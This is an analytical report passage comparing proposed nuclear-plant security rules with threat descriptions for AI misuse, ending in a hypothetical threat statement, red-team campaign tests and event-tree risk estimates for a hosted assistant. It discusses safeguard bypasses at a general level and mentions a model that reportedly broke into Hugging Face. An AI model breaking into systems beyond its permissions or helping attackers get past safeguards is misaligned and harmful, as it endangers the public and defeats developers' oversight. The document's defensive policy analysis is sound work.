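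### A proposed change in what counts as failure

In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a much broader revision of its security rules. It was responding to a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The agency estimates that the changes would save $561 million to about $1 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry.

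The proposal would change what the defence has to achieve. Guards must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the new rule, they would instead have to prevent a release of radioactive material that exceeds certain dose limits. The proposal doesn't change the description of the attackers in 10 CFR 73.1 or the formal definition of radiological sabotage.

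In an event tree, this means the defense counts as having failed only at a later step. Suppose 10 out of 100 mock attacks would damage the core, but in six of those the plant would keep the release below the limit. The failure rate would drop from 10% to 4% without any improvement in the guards.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that the new objective suits a wider range of reactors, including designs without a conventional core. Existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage. The agency seems less sure that new reactors would benefit, since it asked the public whether the new objective would help those reactors when another rule already offers them a flexible one.

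An operator that adopts the new objective would have to look for "achievable target sets". A target set is a minimum combination of equipment, structures and operators' actions whose loss would probably cause a release above the limits. It is achievable if the attackers in the DBT could disable all of it and nobody could then prevent the release in time. The security requirements would depend on the result:

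| Result of the analysis | Requirement |
|---|---|
| No achievable target sets, even without guards or action by operators | Exempt from most of the main physical security rule |
| None, but only because of guards, alarms or action by operators | Ensure that those measures will work during an attack |
| At least one | A full security programme |

Looking at whole combinations is a sensible way to deal with dependence. An analyst who used a containment building's failure rate from ordinary accidents would miss the possibility that attackers who damaged the core would also damage the containment. The definition requires the analyst to consider everything the same attackers could disable.

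The exemption, however, makes the contents of the DBT more important. If attackers are slightly stronger than the DBT assumes, a plant with guards may still have some chance against them. A plant that has no guards because no attacker in the DBT could cause a large release might have much less chance, depending on how much its design can withstand.

### Fewer guards and drills

The proposal would also end the requirement for at least ten armed responders at each plant. Operators could rely partly on local police or other outside forces, or entirely on them with the commissioners' approval. Each guard would take part in two tactical drills a year instead of four, and in a force-on-force exercise every three years instead of every year. Each plant would still hold at least one force-on-force exercise a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission justifies the reduction by citing the good record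 of existing training programmes. New plants have no such record, and the agency asked for comments on whether the change should apply to them.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) opposes most of the plan. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman argues that the plan's real purpose is to save plant owners money. The UCS says guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It also considers local police a poor substitute for a plant's own guards, because police have less training for such an attack and other emergencies could delay them.

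The probability of interruption depends heavily on how long the police could take to arrive. If they need 20 minutes, an alarm has to go off at least 20 minutes before the attackers finish. Attackers could lengthen the delay by causing another emergency nearby, and the IAEA lists the ability to plan a diversion among the skills a DBT should consider. An average response time from ordinary police records would therefore be too optimistic.

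UCS does welcome one part of the proposal, which would tighten protection against theft of some kinds of uranium fuel that terrorists could use in a weapon. Many of the small reactors now seeking licences would need this kind of fuel.

The public comment period ended on 27 July. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the executive order. The security rule was therefore still a proposal then, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

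## Defining a design-basis threat for AI misuse

The NRC gives reactor operators a description of the attackers they must defeat. AI developers have no direct equivalent, but they have some partial substitutes. RAND has published a scale of attackers, some companies name attackers in their safety policies, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to write scenarios of how their models could cause harm.

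### RAND's five levels of attack

RAND (2024) developed its scale for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to prevent model theft. The scale rates operations rather than groups, so a capable gang is rated lower when it attacks targets at random. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the same definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on the theft of research ideas.

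| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| 4 | 100, with varied expertise | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
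| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state built over decades |

Level 3 also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise but may have a lot of access. RAND groups them with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap. A developer could therefore spend enough to defend against level 3 and still be vulnerable to one of them.

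Each level of attack has a matching level of security that should probably stop a single operation of that kind. But RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. If a developer has a 90% chance of stopping each such operation and faces ten in a year, the retry formula gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

The scale resembles a design-basis threat because it lists attackers' numbers, skills and resources, but nobody is required to meet it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework descriptive and leave each developer to decide which attackers to defend against. RAND's levels are also about theft rather than misuse, and a person can misuse a hosted assistant by persuading it to help with a crime, without breaking into anything.

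### Attackers in company safety policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does cover misuse. It matches abilities that a model might have with people who might exploit them:

| Ability of the model | Attackers to plan for |
|---|---|
| Helping to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams with basic technical training, such as a science degree |
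| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Automating the work of leading research teams | Any users, including those with the backing of a top-tier state, and insiders up to the chief executive |

In each case, Anthropic thinks developers should make a strong argument that these people would not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. For the two more demanding cases, this would probably require security at around RAND's level 4. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. It expects to meet the standard for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. The policy doesn't specify how many accounts or attempts an attacker has,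 so two testers could reach different verdicts on the same safeguards.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. If they rely heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the risk report omits important information.

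Much of the testing is internal too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out to build a red-teaming method that would find bypasses at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. In October 2026 it judged that it had succeeded, after comparing an automated system's results with the programme's on its biological-weapons classifiers.

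A company that writes its own threat description can also change it. One of Anthropic's security standards originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, according to Anthropic's history of the policy, the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The wider exclusion may have been realistic, but Anthropic didn't need a regulator's approval to adopt it.

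The consequences of falling short have also changed. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with narrower commitments, arguing that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones. It still promises to delay when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and it can choose to delay at other times. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that it did so in November and could extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

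OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its thresholds by the model's capabilities rather than the attacker's. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits without human help. These thresholds help OpenAI decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but not how skilled or persistent an attacker those safeguards should withstand.

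In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework requires. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

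### Scenarios in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code also leaves the choice of attackers largely to developers. Signatories base their risk modelling on scenarios they write for each systemic risk they identify, and they decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them. A scenario describes how a harm could come about, so it is closer to a path through an event tree than to a design-basis threat. Signatories also state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

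| Scheme | Who chooses the attackers | Who tests | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | RAND defines them; each developer picks a level | Whoever the developer asks | Nothing automatic |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Its staff, bug bounty participants and outside testers | Company leaders decide whether to delay |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI, which sets a threshold for the model's abilities | Its staff and outside testers | OpenAI slows development until safeguards are ready |
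| EU Code | The developer, within broad categories | The developer, in most cases with outside evaluators | The European Commission can act under the EU's AI Act |

A nuclear operator has to defeat attackers that someone else chose, but an AI developer writes most of its own threat description. This is true even under the EU's scheme, the only one that gives a public authority power over the result.

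### How AI misuse differs from an attack on a reactor

A regulator that wanted to write a threat description for AI couldn't simply copy the nuclear one.

| | Nuclear plant | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Reactor and nuclear material at a known site | The model's dangerous abilities, and its weights |
| Attackers | Few, and physically present | Possibly thousands, who look like ordinary users |
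| Cost of a failed try | Probably death or prison | Often only a refusal or a lost account |
| Threats above the stated level | Mainly the government's responsibility | No settled arrangement |
| Secrecy | The exact threat is secret | Companies publish broad classes of attacker |
| Independent testing | The NRC runs mock attacks, but operators will lead them after 2028 | Varies by company and model |
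| Speed of change | Slow for reactors, faster for weapons and tactics | New models and bypasses within months |
| Copies | Each site has its own layout and guards | One model can serve hundreds of millions of people |
| Recall | Operators can shut a reactor down but can't undo a release of radiation | Developers can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights |

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) also compare AI with nuclear power in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They point out that reactors come in a few well-understood designs and that nuclear engineers adopt new technology cautiously. They also think the threat changes less than in cybersecurity, which they consider a better model for AI. But their comparison is with reactor safety, where the main concern is accidents, while nuclear security has to deal with terrorists, who also adapt. The more important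 differences are that online attackers can retry easily, share methods that work, and keep published model weights forever.

Online attackers can retry easily, so the threat description that developers test against should cover a whole campaign, including how many accounts the attacker can lose and still continue. Attackers who fail at a nuclear plant rarely get another chance, so it is reasonable to judge the guards one attack at a time. An online attacker might make 5,000 tries in a few months. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the safeguards could fail on only about two tries in a million, assuming the tries are independent.

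More attackers succeed when they share what they find. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of finding a bypass. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, one person succeeds on average. If whoever finds a bypass publishes it, and everyone uses it before the developer reacts, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 succeed, so the average is 632. Terrorists could also learn from a successful attack on another plant, but they would still have to get past the guards at their own target.

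Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw other people's copies, so response time no longer matters. NTIA, a US government agency, gives the example of Mistral AI, which released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no one party controls it. Attackers can keep attacking a published model for years, using tools that didn't exist when it came out. For published weights, a sensible threat description would assume that attackers can remove every safeguard, and the developer would have to show that the model still couldn't help them much. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, so a developer of a hosted model needs to defend against thieves as well as misusers.

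### A threat statement for a hosted assistant

Suppose a regulator wants to write a threat statement for the assistant in the three-safeguard tree, and that ten days of unrestricted use would give attackers all the help they need. With hypothetical figures, the developer might have to defeat the following attackers:

| Attribute | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Skill | Two people with technical degrees who are good at evading AI safeguards but have no experience of the crime they are planning |
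| Budget | $20,000 |
| Time | Six months |
| Accounts | 50 at the start, plus one replacement a day |
| Shared bypass | Any bypass on a public forum from the day it appears, and any that they can afford to buy |

These attackers fall between RAND's levels 2 and 3 in number and budget. Their attributes should be ones that real attackers could have together, as the IAEA advises for nuclear threats. The pair could use about 230 accounts over six months, which would take their whole budget at $87 each. If an account that passes the identity checks costs only $5, they could afford 4,000, and the regulator should assume more than 230.

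The statement also needs a limit on response time. Here, the developer must close any shared bypass within five days, withdrawing the assistant if necessary, and bypasses may be open for no more than eight days in total in any six months. The five days start when the bypass appears, because attackers can use it before the developer notices it. Without the eight-day limit, the attackers could get their ten days of help from two five-day bypasses.

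Meeting such a limit requires fast detection, which can be expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI wasn't running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

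To pass, the developer has to stop red teams with the same skills and resources as the attackers in two tests:

- **Short bypass:** In 59 simulated six-month campaigns, the red team has a working bypass for eight days. It must never get all the help it needs.
- **Long bypass:** In another 14 campaigns, the red team has a bypass for refusal training and the classifier throughout, so only account review can stop it. Again, it must never succeed.

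The number of campaigns in each test depends on the confidence the regulator wants. If 5% of campaigns succeeded, the chance of 59 failures in a row would be just under 5%, so passing the short-bypass test gives 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%. By the same reasoning, 14 failures in a row give 95% confidence that the success rate is below 20% when a bypass stays open.

This assumes that the campaigns are independent, so 59 campaigns by the same few testers would be weaker evidence. Automated red teaming could make that many campaigns affordable, but the system would have to try varied approaches. A developer that fails either test would have to keep the relevant abilities from the public until it passes.

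The regulator would revise the statement every three months, or sooner if:

- a new model could give attackers the help they need in less than ten days
- ban records or police investigations reveal attackers who exceed any of the assumptions
- accounts or bypasses become much cheaper
- the developer misses the response-time limit

Nuclear officials might review their design-basis threat every 12 to 18 months, but an AI developer could release several models in that time. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and its safety policy went through five versions between February and July 2026.

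### Attackers and harms outside the statement

A state agency with 10,000 accounts would exceed this threat, and so would an employee who can switch off account review. The regulator would have to decide who is responsible for defending against them. Developers may not be able to handle the strongest attackers alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some protections at RAND's levels 4 and 5 might need government help.

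The statement also covers only one developer. Two companies could each stay within the eight-day limit and together still give the same attackers sixteen days of help. A regulator could set a single limit across all assistants with similar abilities, but each company's compliance would then depend on how quickly its competitors closed their bypasses.

The response-time limit would not prevent harms that need less than ten days of help. The statement also doesn't cover an assistant that causes harm without anyone misusing it. The regulator would have to decide whether to keep the exact figures secret, as governments do for nuclear plants.

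### Reporting risk under a stated threat

An event tree can start from this threat. Its initiating event is one pair of attackers, as described, beginning a six-month campaign. The tree then branches on whether the developer keeps to the response-time limit. Suppose its records suggest that it misses the limit in 10% of six-month periods:

| Path | Probability of the path | Chance of getting full help | Contribution |
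|---|---|---|---|
| Limit kept | 90% | Up to 5% | Up to 4.5% |
| Limit missed | 10% | Up to 20% | Up to 2% |
| Total | 100% | | Up to 6.5% |

If 5% of attackers with full help go on to cause harm, the chance of harm is at most about 0.3%, or one in 300. The developer should report this figure with its condition, which is that two people with these resources try for six months. The yearly risk also depends on how many such pairs try. Three pairs a year would cause up to 0.01 harms on average, and 300 pairs would cause up to about one.

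The attackers' chances are also linked. If 100 pairs try during the same six months, up to five get full help when the developer keeps to the limit, and up to 20 when it doesn't. The average of 6.5 matches neither case, so it would be better to report both. An analyst worried about stronger attackers can build a separate tree with success rates for that group.

### Fixed threats and estimated risk

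Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers estimate their risks, independent experts check the estimates, and regulators compare them with limits on how much risk society will accept. Regulators could then compare different kinds of harm and judge whether another safeguard is worth its cost.

The estimates may depend on numbers nobody knows. Suppose the limit is 0.01 harms a year. With the figures above, the assistant passes if three pairs of attackers try each year and fails if four do, so a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to estimate three.

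With a fixed threat, inspectors do not need to estimate how many attackers there are. They can check whether the developer ran all 73 campaigns and closed each bypass within five days. But the result is the same whether three pairs of attackers try each year or 3,000. The developer may also tune its safeguards to the attackers described in the threat statement, and the public may take a pass to mean that the assistant is safe from everyone.

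Anthropic argues in its policy that developers can't yet specify in much detail which tests and protections future models will need, so it asks for strong arguments rather than fixed requirements, preferably judged by third parties. This is more flexible, but without outside review each developer would judge its own arguments, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

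Regulators can combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic analysis of the wider risks. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five do this. They recommend the same combination for AI.

The comparison is good evidence that the two can work together, but AI developers may not be able to supply the guarantees. Touzet and colleagues accept that current models are too opaque for strong guarantees, and call for research into systems that developers can prove safe. Red-team tests can't replace such a proof, because the true success rate could be almost 5% even after 59 campaigns have all failed. A fixed threat for AI would therefore set a firm requirement that developers could support only with statistical evidence.

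Using both approaches could still be better than using either alone. A regulator could make passing the tests a condition of release, even if the estimated risk was low. It could then use event trees to estimate what the tests don't measure, such as how much the risk would fall if the developer closed bypasses in one day instead of five. If most of the estimated remaining risk came from attackers with larger budgets, the regulator would have a reason to strengthen the threat statement.
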